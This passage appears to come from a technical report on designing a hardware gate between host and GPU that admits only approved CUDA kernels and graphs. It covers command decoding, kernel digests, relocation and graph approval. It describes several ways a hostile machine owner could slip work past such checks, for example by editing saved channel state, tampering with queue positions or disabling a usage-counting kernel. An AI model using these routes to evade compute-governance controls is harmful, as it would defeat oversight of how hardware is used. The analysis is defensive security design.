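The GPU keeps recent translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). After changing a table, the driver sends a command to clear the outdated entries. Until the GPU has carried out that command, an address affected by the change might lead to either the old page or the new one. A cautious gate would hold back any launch that depended on such an address.

### Control messages to the GPU's system processor

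Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that starts the chip and manages its resources. The part of the driver that runs in the operating system controls the GSP by sending it messages, which do not pass through any pushbuffer.

Gu and colleagues captured these messages on an H100 and decoded 1,588 command types, using definitions from NVIDIA's software development kit. The messages travel through two queues in host memory, one for commands to the GSP and one for its answers. A table of 129 physical addresses lists its own page, one header page per queue and 63 content pages per queue. The GSP fetches commands from host memory, so the gate sees them as replies to reads, just as it sees pushbuffer commands.

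Some of the messages can change the state the gate is tracking. One type tells the GSP to copy data between host memory and GPU memory. In confidential computing mode, where the driver cannot write to protected GPU memory directly, Gu and colleagues counted 3,941 writes and 453 reads of this type over one virtual machine's lifetime. If the gate missed one of these writes, its copy of a ring or page table could go out of date undetected. The message contents were encrypted in this mode, so a gate without the keys could not read them.

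The queue headers, which contain a read position and a write position, are not encrypted. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who changes those positions could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder messages. The gate therefore has to check which messages the GSP will act on as well as what they contain. It also needs message definitions that match the installed driver, because NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver and can change both together.

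A gate could avoid some of this work by allowing only the message types that ordinary operation requires. It would take a separate study to find out how many of the 1,588 types those are, and which of them can affect a launch.

### Two ways to copy data

When a CUDA program copies data to the GPU, the driver chooses between two methods based on the size of the copy. Yan and colleagues observed the driver switching methods at 24 KiB with CUDA 13.0.

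Below that size, the driver puts the data in the pushbuffer, right after commands that give the destination and the length. The compute engine then writes the data to GPU memory. A gate that decodes the pushbuffer receives the data and its destination together. It only has to avoid parsing the data as commands.

For copies of 24 KiB or more, the pushbuffer contains only the source and destination addresses and the length. A copy engine fetches the data with separate reads, and the replies mix with other traffic on the link. To determine which data went where, the gate must translate the source address into bus addresses, match the copy engine's reads to them, and assign each piece of data to its place at the destination.

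The threshold exists because the compute engine starts a transfer sooner, in about 24 nanoseconds against about 500 for the copy engine, but the copy engine reaches a higher top speed, at 22 GiB per second against 17.5. The GPU does not enforce the threshold. When Yan and colleagues wrote their own commands, they could use either method for transfers of up to 31 KiB, the most the compute engine accepted. A gate therefore cannot assume that small items, such as a launch descriptor or a short kernel, will arrive in the pushbuffer.

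### Holding the doorbell or withholding the commands

The gate can stop a launch by holding back the doorbell write or by withholding the reply that carries the commands.

Holding the doorbell is the simpler option. PCIe writes need no reply, so nothing times out. Yan and colleagues' capture tool did this, and the GPU tolerated the delay. A hardware gate has to take the doorbell write out of the stream. Under the ordering rules that Intel lists, later writes and read replies are normally not allowed to overtake an earlier write, so stopping the stream at the doorbell would also delay data for kernels that were already running.

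This method can miss work because the owner can still add entries until the GPU reads GP_PUT. The gate could prevent this by controlling GP_PUT as well. If USERD is in GPU memory, the gate can hold back writes to GP_PUT. If USERD is in host memory, the gate can answer the GPU's read with the last value it approved.

The owner may be able to start work without writing to the doorbell. According to NVIDIA's manual, when the GPU switches to a channel, it can use the GP_PUT value saved in RAMFC until it has read the current one from USERD. An owner who controls the operating system could write a new value into RAMFC and submit a new runlist, which might start work. The gate would therefore have to treat runlist changes as possible launches too.

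Withholding the reply is more exact, because the GPU cannot execute commands it has not received, no matter how it was notified of the work. Other traffic can continue, because replies to different reads may overtake each other. But the method fails for commands already in GPU memory.

The gate also has a deadline, because a device that sends a read request waits only a limited time for the reply. Intel's *Stratix V Avalon-ST Interface with SR-IOV PCIe Solutions* lists four ranges for this limit, which together run from 50 microseconds to 64 seconds. On devices that support the option, system software can choose the value, so the owner could set a short limit to disrupt the gate unless the gate blocked that setting.

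What happens after a timeout depends on the device. AMD's *Completion Timeout* (2022) describes a bridge that reports success and supplies filler of zeros and ones. If a GPU treated this filler as commands, the effect would depend on the filler's position among them. NVIDIA defines a word of all zeros as a command that does nothing, and a word of all ones would decode as the end of a segment. But after a header, the GPU would read either word as a value, such as an address or a length.

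It would be safer for the gate to answer before the deadline and replace the forbidden command with zeros. It would have to replace the header and all its values together, which it can do only if it has not yet released the header. The gate therefore needs to receive a whole command before releasing any of it.

### Changing commands after the check

Suppose the gate responds to a doorbell write by reading the pushbuffer from host memory. It finds an approved launch and forwards the doorbell. The GPU later sends its own read request for the same address, but by then the owner has replaced the commands, so the GPU runs a different launch from the one the gate approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

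Checking the reply on its way to the GPU avoids the problem for that reply, because the gate inspects the same bytes the GPU receives. But a launch can extend over several reads. If the gate holds the first replies until it has seen the later ones, the two can deadlock, because the GPU might not request the later data until it has processed the first replies. To break the deadlock, the gate would have to fetch the rest of the segment itself, and the owner could then change the segment before the GPU's request arrived.

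The remedy is for the gate to serve the GPU from its own copy. The gate reads the segment once, checks it and stores it. When the GPU requests the segment, the gate replies with the stored copy instead of forwarding the request to the host, using the tag from the GPU's request and splitting the data as PCIe requires. Changes the owner makes to the original after the gate has read it do not reach the GPU.

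The gate has to keep each copy until the GPU can no longer request it. A channel's saved state has separate fields for how far the GPU has fetched and how far it has processed, so the channel may fetch some commands again after losing its turn. If the gate had already deleted its copy, the second request would go to host memory. GP_GET indicates which GPFIFO entries the GPU has finished with, but the value in USERD can lag behind, and the driver can turn the updates off. A late value is harmless because it only makes the gate keep the copy longer than necessary. Without updates, the gate would need another signal, such as a semaphore release that it had checked itself.

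In ordinary use, the copies would be small. The segment for the 64 MB copy is 60 bytes, and even a segment that contains the data for a small transfer is not much larger than 24 KiB. The control-message queues need the same protection, and their 129 pages total about half a megabyte.

A hostile owner could make the gate store far more. The length field in a GPFIFO entry has 21 bits, which allows a segment of almost 8 MiB. One segment of that size on each of 4,096 channels would take up 32 GiB, and a channel can have many segments waiting. The gate therefore needs limits on segment length and total storage. When its memory is full, it can hold back new work until the GPU has finished with some of the old.

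## How could the gate tie a launch to an approved kernel?

Decoding a launch gives the gate only the address where the GPU will start running code. To approve the launch, the gate also needs a record of which code is at which address, and the record has to stay correct for as long as the code can run.

### How kernel code gets into GPU memory

A compiler translates a CUDA kernel into PTX, an intermediate language that works across GPU generations, and then into SASS, the machine code of one generation. The second translation can happen in advance or while the program is running. A program file often contains a "fat binary", which holds versions of the same kernel for several kinds of GPU. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that monitors which kernels a program launches and how they run. The paper notes that NVIDIA's software picks the version that fits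 the GPU, copies it to GPU memory and launches it without verifying that it is the intended kernel.

The driver loads kernels in groups called modules. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for starting AI services faster, reports that by default the driver loads a module only when the program first launches one of its kernels or explicitly requests the module. New code can therefore arrive at any point in a run, so the gate cannot do all its checking at startup.

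A module crossing the link looks like any other data. A small one can travel inside the pushbuffer, a copy engine can fetch a larger one, and the host can write code straight into GPU memory. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that NVIDIA's page tables have no bit that makes a page executable, so the GPU will run the contents of any page it can read.

The gate could compute a digest of everything the host uploads, but most of that is model weights and other data. It would take less computation if the host's software announced each module before sending it, so that the gate hashed only those modules. This would not depend on the owner being honest. The gate would block a forbidden kernel whether or not the owner announced it, because an announced kernel's digest wouldn't match the approved list and an unannounced kernel would never enter the record.

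Alternatively, the gate could wait for the first launch and read the code back from GPU memory. Guo and colleagues built a tool that copied out GPU memory by DMA and reconstructed the page tables from it, so reading the code back is feasible when confidential computing is off. This delays the first launch, but it also covers code that arrived by a route the gate didn't monitor. *SAGE* (2022) describes how to run the check on the GPU itself. A small verification program first proves that it is intact by computing a checksum of its own code within a time limit, then checks the kernel shortly before the kernel runs.

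### Computing the digest

WarpGuard computes its digest from the position and opcode of every instruction in the kernel and in all the functions the kernel can call. It does this before the first launch of each function and reuses the result later. The digest has to cover the called functions because the owner could otherwise replace one of them and leave the kernel itself unchanged. But an opcode gives only the type of operation, and the rest of an instruction contains registers, addresses and constants. For example, Guo and colleagues print a 16-byte instruction that includes a 32-bit constant. If a digest left out everything but the opcodes and their positions, the owner could change what a kernel computes without changing its digest.

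WarpGuard uses the hash function FNV-1a, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate forgery, and its output has only 64 bits. This matters less for Lindenmeier and colleagues, who trust the operating system and the driver. A gate that guards against the owner should hash every byte with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256.

The gate can then compare the digest with a stored list or check a signature. A list is simple, and removing an entry withdraws a kernel. With signatures, the gate only has to store the approver's public key, because each module comes with its own signature. The signed statement can also include the kernel's size, its entry point and limits on its arguments. Withdrawing a signed kernel is harder, because the gate needs a list of revoked signatures.

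Gu and colleagues report that a security processor on Hopper GPUs checks NVIDIA's signatures on the system processor's firmware before starting it. The chip has no equivalent check for the kernels that customers load.

Both methods need someone to approve the code in advance, which is difficult for kernels that a framework such as PyTorch can generate during a run. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave such kernels to future work. One solution is to generate the kernels earlier. Foundry runs an AI service once offline, saves the compiled kernels, and catalogues each one by its binary's digest and its function name. Later runs load the saved kernels instead of recompiling them. Liu and colleagues did this for speed, but an approver could check and sign the same catalogue. This would suit a service that runs the same model every day better than a researcher who changes kernels every few minutes.

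### Code that changes while loading

A kernel's bytes in GPU memory can differ from those in the program file. Some call instructions contain the absolute address of the function they call, so the driver fills in these addresses after deciding where to put the module, a step called relocation. Two untampered loads of the same kernel at different addresses can therefore produce different digests.

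The gate could set these address fields to zero before hashing and separately check that each one points to the right approved function, but it would need to know where the fields are. AMD makes this easier by using a public format. According to LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend*, the compiler produces a standard ELF file, the format Linux uses for ordinary programs, and a standard linker prepares it for loading. NVIDIA's packaging is less open. *CRIUgpu* (2025), which describes a system for saving and restoring GPU programs, explains that tools that intercept kernel loading have to reverse-engineer part of the CUDA runtime to extract the right code from a fat binary. A gate that hashes the bytes sent to GPU memory doesn't need to handle the fat binary, but it still has to account for relocation.

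Another solution is to load everything at the same addresses each time. Foundry reserves a large range of virtual addresses starting at a fixed address and places each allocation directly after the last. If the program makes the same allocations in the same order, it gets the same addresses. A module that loads at the same address each time should then have the same digest, as long as the driver makes no other changes.

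Some modules also need changes after loading. Liu and colleagues give the example of DeepEP, a library that moves data between GPUs for mixture-of-experts models. Its kernels depend on NVSHMEM, NVIDIA's library for sharing memory between GPUs, which has to set up pointers inside every loaded module. The gate's record therefore has to separate a module's code, which must not change, from data that is allowed to change.

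### Keeping the record correct

The record should use physical addresses, because the same virtual address can map to approved code on one channel and to something else on another. At each launch, the gate translates the virtual address with its copy of the GPU page tables and looks up the physical address in the record.

A kernel often covers several pages, and the gate has to check every page and the order they are in. Suppose the owner swaps the second and third pages of an approved kernel in the page table. Every physical page still contains approved code, but the GPU would run the instructions in a different order. If the owner instead maps a new page at the kernel's virtual address, the lookup finds no approved code there, and the gate refuses the launch.

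When the host writes to GPU memory, directly or through copy commands, the gate can compare the destination with its record. The simplest rule is that any write to approved code cancels the approval. The gate then doesn't need to track when the driver frees a module's memory, because the approval ends as soon as the driver reuses that memory.

This rule is harder to apply because the GPU executes commands some time after the gate passes them on, and commands on different channels can run in any order. If a launch and a write to the same code are both waiting, either could happen first. The gate therefore has to hold the write until every launch that uses the code has finished, then hold new launches until the write is complete and the new contents have passed the check.

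Kernels can also overwrite code, and those writes never cross the link. The GPU's page tables have a read-only bit, but Guo and colleagues found that the driver leaves it unset even for pages that contain code. The gate could require the bit to be set for every approved page and block page-table changes that clear it. Because the bit applies to a mapping rather than to the memory itself, the gate would also have to block a second, writable mapping of the same page.

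Even if the approved code were perfectly protected, the GPU could still run other code. A memory error in an approved kernel can send execution to another address, and the GPU will treat whatever is there as instructions. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced an attack of this kind and detected it by adding logging code to the kernel. The launch would look normal at the link, so whoever approves the kernels must check them for memory errors as well as forbidden computations. The approval must also cover the driver's own GPU code. Guo and colleagues report that some of this code goes into GPU memory with every CUDA program.

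Graviton, an earlier research design, avoids much of this record-keeping by changing the GPU. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), it sends all requests for GPU resources through the GPU's command processor instead of the driver. The command processor therefore both protects the code and tracks who owns each piece of memory, which with an external gate has to be inferred from traffic.

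### An example with 50 kernels

Suppose a module contains 50 kernels of 8 KiB each, or 512 instructions of 16 bytes. The driver places the 400 KiB of code at physical addresses 0x40000000 to 0x40063FFF, and each kernel fills two 4 KiB pages. For simplicity, no kernel calls code outside its own 8 KiB.

The host announces the upload, and a copy engine fetches the code through the gate. The gate computes a 32-byte digest for each of the 50 kernels and finds them all on the approved list. With 16 more bytes per kernel for the address and length, the record is 2,400 bytes. The gate also checks that all 100 pages are read-only, and it waits for the copy to finish before it allows any launches.

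The host then launches kernel 18. The code address in the launch descriptor translates to 0x40022000, where kernel 18 begins, so the gate lets the launch through. If the address had been 0x40022010, the gate would have refused the launch, because starting at the second instruction would run a different program, even though the bytes there are also approved.

While kernel 18 is running, the host asks to make three pages writable and copy 12 KiB of new data to 0x40021000. The copy would replace the second half of kernel 17 and all of kernel 18. The gate's table changes as follows:

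| Event | Kernels 1–16 | Kernel 17 | Kernel 18 | Kernels 19–50 | Kernels that may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload begins | Loading | Loading | Loading | Loading | 0 |
| Digests match and copy finishes | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | 50 |
| Kernel 18 starts | Approved | Approved | Approved, running | Approved | 50 |
| Overwrite requested; gate holds it | Approved | Suspended | Suspended, running | Approved | 48 |
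| Kernel 18 finishes; gate releases the overwrite | Approved | Removed | Removed | Approved | 48 |
| Original bytes of kernels 17 and 18 uploaded again | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | 50 |

After the overwrite, the host can still launch kernel 19, which starts at 0x40024000. It can't launch kernel 17, even though the first half is intact. To restore kernel 17, the host has to send all 8 KiB again, because the gate kept only the digest and can't use it to verify half a kernel. Before the gate allows launches of the restored kernels, it checks that their pages are read-only again.

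If the gate stored one digest for the whole module, its record would be smaller, but the same 12 KiB write would block all 50 kernels.

### Arguments and constants

An approved kernel can behave very differently depending on its inputs. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector gives each thread room for 64 values. The number of values each thread writes is the number of matrix columns divided by the product of the block height and the number of blocks. With 16 blocks of height 8, a matrix with 8,192 columns produces 64 values per thread, which just fit. With 16,384 columns, each thread writes 128 values and overwrites neighbouring memory. The same happens with 8,192 columns if the owner halves the number of blocks.

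A gate could prevent this by enforcing a limit that the approver signed along with the code. Here, the number of columns divided by the height and the number of blocks must not exceed 64. Grid and block sizes are the easiest to check because they are fixed fields in the launch descriptor. For arguments that are ordinary numbers, the gate also needs to know each one's position and allowed range.

Pointers are harder to bound. The gate can check that a pointer leads to memory the kernel may use, but the kernel's code determines how far it reads or writes from there. The approver would have to work out those limits beforehand, perhaps with an analysis like the one the research system Honeycomb runs when it loads a kernel. Some pointers are also hard to find. Liu and colleagues report that newer versions of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, pack them into structures whose layout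 is private. The gate could treat such a structure as a block of bytes and accept only values that have appeared before, but those values can change when the program allocates memory differently.

The gate has little control over the data behind the pointers, such as a model's weights. But it should include the module's fixed constants in the digest and protect them like code, because they are known in advance and can influence which instructions run. For example, GPUs have an instruction that jumps to an address from a table. The gate also has to give the GPU its own copy of any arguments it has checked, as it does with commands.

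Launching the wrong approved kernel can also do harm. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that reports no obstacles. To address this, WarpGuard uses a policy that lists the kernels and launch sizes allowed at each point where the CPU program launches a kernel. In the prototype, a person still has to compare the recorded launches with the policy. A gate can't use this method against an owner who controls the CPU program, because the owner could launch any kernel from any point. The gate could instead restrict each channel to certain kernels or to a fixed order of launches.

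### Decoding, caching or rewriting

A gate could use the record in three ways. The most direct is to **decode** every launch. The gate follows the command stream, finds the launch descriptor, calculates the code address and looks it up in the record. If the code and its arguments pass, the gate forwards the owner's commands unchanged. This works with existing software and allows launches in any combination. But the gate must interpret every command that can affect a launch, such as a change of base address, in the same way as the GPU.

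A gate can avoid some of the decoding by caching earlier decisions. The simplest cache is the record of approved code, which saves the gate from rehashing a kernel at every launch. A more ambitious cache would cover whole pushbuffer segments. The approver would run a workload on a trusted machine, examine its commands and store a digest of each segment. The gate would then match repeated segments against these digests without parsing them.

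However, identical segments may be rare. Liu and colleagues note that the driver can return different memory addresses each time the same program runs, and the commands contain those addresses. Foundry's fixed memory layout would remove this difference, but the arguments and the values that signal completion can still change between launches, so the gate would need templates that let some fields vary, with a rule for each of those fields.

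Foundry offers some evidence that a few templates can cover a lot of work. It saves CUDA graphs, which are recorded sets of GPU operations that the host can start with one call. Liu and colleagues captured a graph for every batch size from 1 to 512 for the language model Qwen3-14B and found only 22 different structures. Graphs with the same structure differed only in details such as arguments and launch sizes. But these templates describe graphs at the level of CUDA's programming interface, and the commands on the link may vary more.

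A matching segment is also not enough to approve a launch, because it contains only the address of the launch descriptor. The owner could change the descriptor, the arguments or the code without changing the segment. A safe cache therefore still needs the address-to-code record and a check of everything the segment points to. The owner could also replay an approved segment at the wrong moment, for example to process the same data twice.

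The gate could instead **rewrite** launches. In the mildest version, it replaces the code address in the owner's descriptor with the address of a protected copy of the approved kernel. In the strictest version, the host sends only a request, such as "kernel 18" with a grid size and arguments, and the gate builds the descriptor and all the GPU commands itself. The owner then cannot hide an unusual command in the stream.

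Graviton works in a similar way. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) explains that Graviton's runtime, the software library between the program and the GPU, encrypts kernels and commands before sending them. A program on the GPU decrypts them and puts them in protected memory that the driver cannot reach. Graviton trusts the runtime, which belongs to the user it protects. A gate that guards against the owner would have to encrypt the kernels and commands itself.

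| Design | Relies on | Vendor documentation it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | A parser that agrees with the GPU in every case, and an accurate copy of the GPU's state | All methods that can affect a launch, every accepted descriptor version, and the page-table format | A forbidden kernel starts unnoticed, or an unfamiliar command blocks legitimate work |
| Cache | The approver's analysis of the original, and proof that its addresses still lead to the same contents | Little for exact matches at run time, but much more for the first approval and for fields that vary | Harmless changes cause refusals, or an approved segment runs in the wrong context |
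| Rewrite | The gate's own loader and command builder, and control of every other route to the GPU | Enough to build each supported operation correctly | Programs crash, give wrong results or lack features, or the owner starts work through a route left open |

Rewriting looks strongest against a hostile owner because its designers need to understand only the commands that the gate sends, while a decoder must handle any command the owner can invent. Mesa's open-source driver shows that people outside NVIDIA can build working launches. But a gate that builds all commands is in effect a new GPU driver. It would have to support the features that CUDA programs expect, and the extra code would make it harder to audit. A plausible compromise is to rewrite kernel launches, decode a short list of simpler operations such as copies, and refuse everything else.

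### Refusing unknown commands

Both the decoding gate and this compromise need a default-deny rule, which blocks every method that the designers have not explicitly allowed. With 12-bit method addresses, each engine has at most 4,096 methods, so the rule fits in a 512-byte table per engine, with one bit for each method.

One header can write to several methods, so the gate has to calculate the address for each value before applying the rule. Besides incrementing headers, Mesa describes headers that send every value to the same method and headers that move to the next method after the first value and then stay there. If the gate checked only the first address, the owner could start with an allowed method and continue into a forbidden one.

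Some methods are safe only with certain values, so the gate can't simply allow or block them. Others call macros, which are short programs stored on the GPU that can issue more methods. Mesa's driver uses such a method, and one of its macros sets a privileged register. Allowing macro calls without checking the macros would let the owner hide commands from the parser. The gate would have to approve macros when the host uploads them, as it does with kernels, or refuse all macros.

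The rule's main drawback is that it blocks legitimate features. CUDA graph launches, for example, contain the undocumented commands that Yan and colleagues found, so a strict gate would refuse these launches until NVIDIA explained the commands or someone worked out their meaning by experiment. Allowing a command because it appears often in normal traffic would be risky, since an owner could send it with values that the normal driver never uses.

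A driver update can bring new commands into ordinary use. Yan and colleagues launched the same kind of graph, a chain of 2,000 short kernels, on the same GPU with two versions of NVIDIA's software. The launch took 45,476 bytes of commands with CUDA 11.8 and 2,216 bytes with CUDA 13.0. A parser built only for the older pattern would probably have rejected the newer one, and a cache of old segments would not have matched it.

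However, the update does not change what the GPU's hardware can do. The owner could have sent the new commands by hand before NVIDIA's driver started using them. The security analysis should therefore cover every command that a GPU generation accepts, whichever driver is installed. After a driver update, the main question is which additional commands the gate should allow so that legitimate programs keep working. New GPU firmware is an exception because it can change how the chip behaves.

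An update can also change the driver's own GPU code, which then needs new digests. The simplest approach is to test the driver, the parser rules and the list of approved code together, then release them as one signed package. In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, chosen in advance, had authorised it, and different kinds of update could need different approvers. Petrie and Aarne also describe rollback protection, which stops a device from installing older firmware. The gate would need the same protection for its list, or the owner could reinstall an old version that still included a withdrawn kernel.

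Such approval takes time, so when NVIDIA releases an urgent security fix, the data centre would have to keep running the vulnerable driver or stop work until the approvers had tested the new one. If the approvers are rival states, any of them with a veto could also delay an update to slow down the others.

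## What happens with CUDA graphs and work the GPU launches itself?

Each kernel launch described so far sends its own commands across the link. The CPU takes time to prepare those commands, so when kernels are short, the GPU can be left waiting for the host. AI software therefore bundles launches or lets the GPU start work itself, which leaves the gate less to inspect.

### How a program uses a CUDA graph

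*ForgeMegakernel* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, notes that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, replay recorded CUDA graphs by default. In NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, part of the company's programming guide, a graph's operations are nodes and the dependencies between them are edges. A node might be a kernel launch or a copy, and an edge makes one node wait for another. A program uses a graph in four steps:

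1. Record. The program can add nodes one by one or capture them. During capture, it makes its usual calls, but CUDA adds the operations to the graph instead of sending them to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Graph*, an introductory guide, PyTorch uses capture, while TensorFlow and JAX build their graphs explicitly.
2. Instantiate. The driver takes a snapshot of the graph, validates it and builds the launch descriptors.
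3. Upload. The driver sends the descriptors to the GPU. As NVIDIA's *Enabling Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Device Graph Launch* explains, this happens during the first launch if the program has not asked for it earlier.
4. Launch. One call starts the whole graph, and the program can repeat the call as often as it likes.

After a CUDA graph is launched, the GPU starts each operation in it without the CPU, as *PyGraph* (2025) describes. Recording and instantiation happen mainly on the host, so the gate can't inspect a graph well until the host uploads it.

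### How little a graph launch sends

The 2,000-kernel graph that Yan and colleagues launched with two CUDA versions was the longest in a series that began with a single kernel. The identical kernels each waited for the previous one, then multiplied the elements of an array by a constant. The team timed the launches with NVIDIA's unmodified driver, then repeated them with their capture tool.

| Measurement | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
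|---|---|---|
| CPU launch time, 1 kernel | 1.8 microseconds | 1.9 microseconds |
| CPU launch time, 2,000 kernels | 209 microseconds | 5.9 microseconds |
| Commands, 1 kernel | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands, 2,000 kernels | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Doorbell writes | Increase with chain length | Always one |

With CUDA 13.0, the longest chain took about 1.1 bytes of commands per kernel. A launch descriptor is far larger (256 bytes in the Kepler version), so the launch commands can't contain one for every kernel. Under CUDA 11.8, the commands took 23 bytes per kernel, which is enough for an address and a trigger but still not for a descriptor.

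This implies that the descriptors are already on the GPU, although Yan and colleagues did not trace them. The byte counts alone would also fit a GPU that fetched descriptors from host memory during the launch, or one that built them from a single template, since all the kernels were identical. But NVIDIA's description of the upload step and its launch timings both support the inference. According to NVIDIA's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements*, the first launch uploads the work descriptions and takes longer for larger graphs. Later launches on Ampere GPUs take about 2.5 microseconds plus roughly 1 nanosecond per kernel.

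A gate that reads only the launch-time traffic therefore cannot check each kernel in a graph. It could read the descriptors back from GPU memory before every launch, but reading 512,000 bytes at the A40's top copy speed of 22 GiB per second would take about 22 microseconds, almost four times as long as the CPU needs to launch the chain. The practical alternative is to check the graph once, when the host uploads it, and then make sure it stays the same.

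### Approving a whole graph

In graph-level admission, the gate inspects a graph at upload, records its location in GPU memory, and later allows launches of that graph without rechecking each kernel. The gate still needs the address-to-code record, because every descriptor must lead to approved code.

A digest of the uploaded bytes would be of little use on its own, since addresses can differ from one run to the next. The gate should first replace each address with what it leads to. A code address becomes the digest of a kernel, and a data address becomes a numbered buffer of a certain size. The gate can then compute a digest of the fixed parts and check the variable parts against limits that the approver has signed:

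| Part of the graph | Check at upload | If the host changes it later |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | Digest matches the approved kernel for that node | Treat the graph as new |
| Edges | Order matches the approved graph | Treat the graph as new |
| Grid sizes and numerical arguments | Values are within the signed limits | Check the new values |
| Pointers | Each leads to a buffer that the kernel may use | Check the new pointers |
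| Copies | Destination contains no code, descriptors or page tables | Check the new addresses and length |
| Nodes switched on or off | Combination is on the approved list | Check the new combination |

The digest should include the graph's edges because the order of approved kernels can matter as much as the kernels themselves. Unlike individual launches, a graph gives the gate this order in advance, which makes composition attacks easier to prevent.

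### Changes to an approved graph

Programs often keep a graph and change its arguments, for example to process new data. NVIDIA lets them update single nodes or supply a second graph with the same structure and new values. An update applies from the next launch and does not affect a launch that is already running. Because a program can queue several updates and launches, the gate has to match each launch with the version of the graph it will run.

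An update can also replace the kernel a node runs. NVIDIA's programming guide forbids only certain replacements, such as switching from a function without dynamic parallelism (the ability to launch further kernels) to one that has it. NVIDIA's introductory guide, however, describes a node's operation as immutable after instantiation. The gate should treat any update to a kernel node as a possible change of code. It also can't rely on NVIDIA's restrictions, because they don't apply to an owner who writes the descriptors by hand.

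A program can build a graph with more operations than it needs, then switch individual nodes on or off before each launch. Twenty such nodes allow more than a million combinations, and the approver may have considered only one. For example, an owner might leave every approved kernel's code intact but switch off the kernel that counts how much computation a job has used.

Approval should lapse when the host overwrites the graph's code or descriptors, a page-table change moves either of them, the approver withdraws one of the kernels, or the GPU resets. A change to data pages should not by itself cancel approval. According to NVIDIA, CUDA may change the physical memory behind a graph's own allocations at any time during instantiation, launch or execution, while the virtual addresses stay fixed. Several graphs can share the same physical memory if they do not run at the same time. If every such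 change cancelled approval, the gate would keep rechecking graphs that nobody had tampered with. When data pages move to new physical memory, the gate only needs to confirm that this memory contains no protected code or descriptors.

Kernels could also overwrite the descriptors from inside the GPU. Read-only mappings would prevent this, but NVIDIA's format is private, and the GPU may need to write to part of the uploaded graph while running it. The gate's designers would have to find out which parts they can make read-only.

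Programs already accept a delay before a graph's first launch, which leaves some time for all these checks. For a chain of 1,025 kernels, NVIDIA measured 1,526 microseconds for instantiation and 175 for the first launch on the CPU. *Accelerating Intra-Node GPU-to-GPU Communication Through Multi-Path Transfers with CUDA Graphs* (2026) reports up to 3 milliseconds to instantiate a graph of only 34 nodes. A check at upload would add little time to a job that launches the same graph thousands of times, but more to one that keeps changing its graphs.

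### The undocumented launch commands

The private command format is a bigger obstacle than time. Yan and colleagues counted bytes and doorbell writes rather than guess what the undocumented commands in a graph launch do.

A gate has to check what each of these commands does, as well as count them, because one might start a graph partway through or change a descriptor just before the GPU uses it. Either would let the owner get around the check at upload. The gate also has to interpret the uploaded descriptors to find the code addresses and arguments inside them.

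A strict gate that blocks graph launches for this reason would force programs to launch their kernels individually. To reduce the added overhead, the gate could store a list of approved launches and, when the host requests that list, send the ordinary commands for each launch itself. The host would still make only one request, but the GPU would lose the benefit of having the whole graph in its memory.

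### Graphs that change or branch on the GPU

In some graphs, a running kernel can alter other nodes. The program has to opt a node in when it creates the graph, according to *How to use the device-side CUDA Graph APIs?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The program then receives a handle, and a kernel that has the handle can change the node's arguments, according to the documentation of Modular, an AI software company. NVIDIA's *cudaGraphKernelNodeUpdate Struct Reference* lists two more properties that a kernel can change, the grid size and whether the node is on or off, but it does not list the node's kernel code.

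These changes happen inside the GPU, so none of them cross the link. The gate can refuse graphs with updatable nodes at upload, if it can recognise them. Otherwise, the approver has to examine the kernel that makes the changes and confirm it stays within the limits.

Conditional nodes let the GPU select which parts of a graph run. An IF node runs a part or skips it, a SWITCH node runs one of several parts, and a WHILE node repeats a part until a condition becomes zero. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes* explains that programs would otherwise have to split the graph and return control to the CPU for each decision. A kernel sets the condition, so the gate can't observe which branch runs or how many times a part repeats. But the host supplies every branch in advance, so the gate can check them all at upload and guarantee that only approved branches run.

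A loop can last as long as the machine is on. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system built at NVIDIA in which the host launches one graph at startup. A network card writes each image directly into GPU memory. Inside a WHILE node, one part of the graph checks for a new image, and an IF node processes it. At 60 images per second, a single launch covers 216,000 images an hour. Removing the CPU from the loop reduced the variation in camera-to-display delay from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, so developers can have good reason to want such loops.

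The host in this system can still end the loop by setting a flag, which the graph checks on every pass. Similarly, the approver could require every long loop to check a flag in host memory, and the gate could answer the GPU's read with a value that means "stop". The gate could then end the work on any pass, but it could not stop just one kernel.

### Graphs launched by a kernel

A kernel can also start a separate graph. The host must first instantiate that graph for launching from the GPU and upload it. Only the host can update it, and the changes take effect only after another upload.

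NVIDIA illustrates this with a program that decompresses files. The host uploads three graphs, one for each compression format, and launches a scheduler kernel. The scheduler checks the first file's format, starts the matching graph, and queues itself to run again for the next file. Launching a graph from the GPU takes less than half as long as launching it from the host.

After the host's launch, the link carries no command for the individual files. The gate can approve the scheduler and the three graphs as a set at upload, but the approver has to accept any order and number of runs that the scheduler's code allows. NVIDIA limits a graph to starting 120 others immediately during one run, but that count resets when the parent graph launches again, so it doesn't cap the total.

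Withdrawing approval is also harder than with ordinary graphs. If an approver withdraws approval for one of the three graphs while the scheduler is running, the gate has no later launch to block, so it would have to stop the scheduler to ensure that the graph does not run again.

### Kernels launched by a kernel

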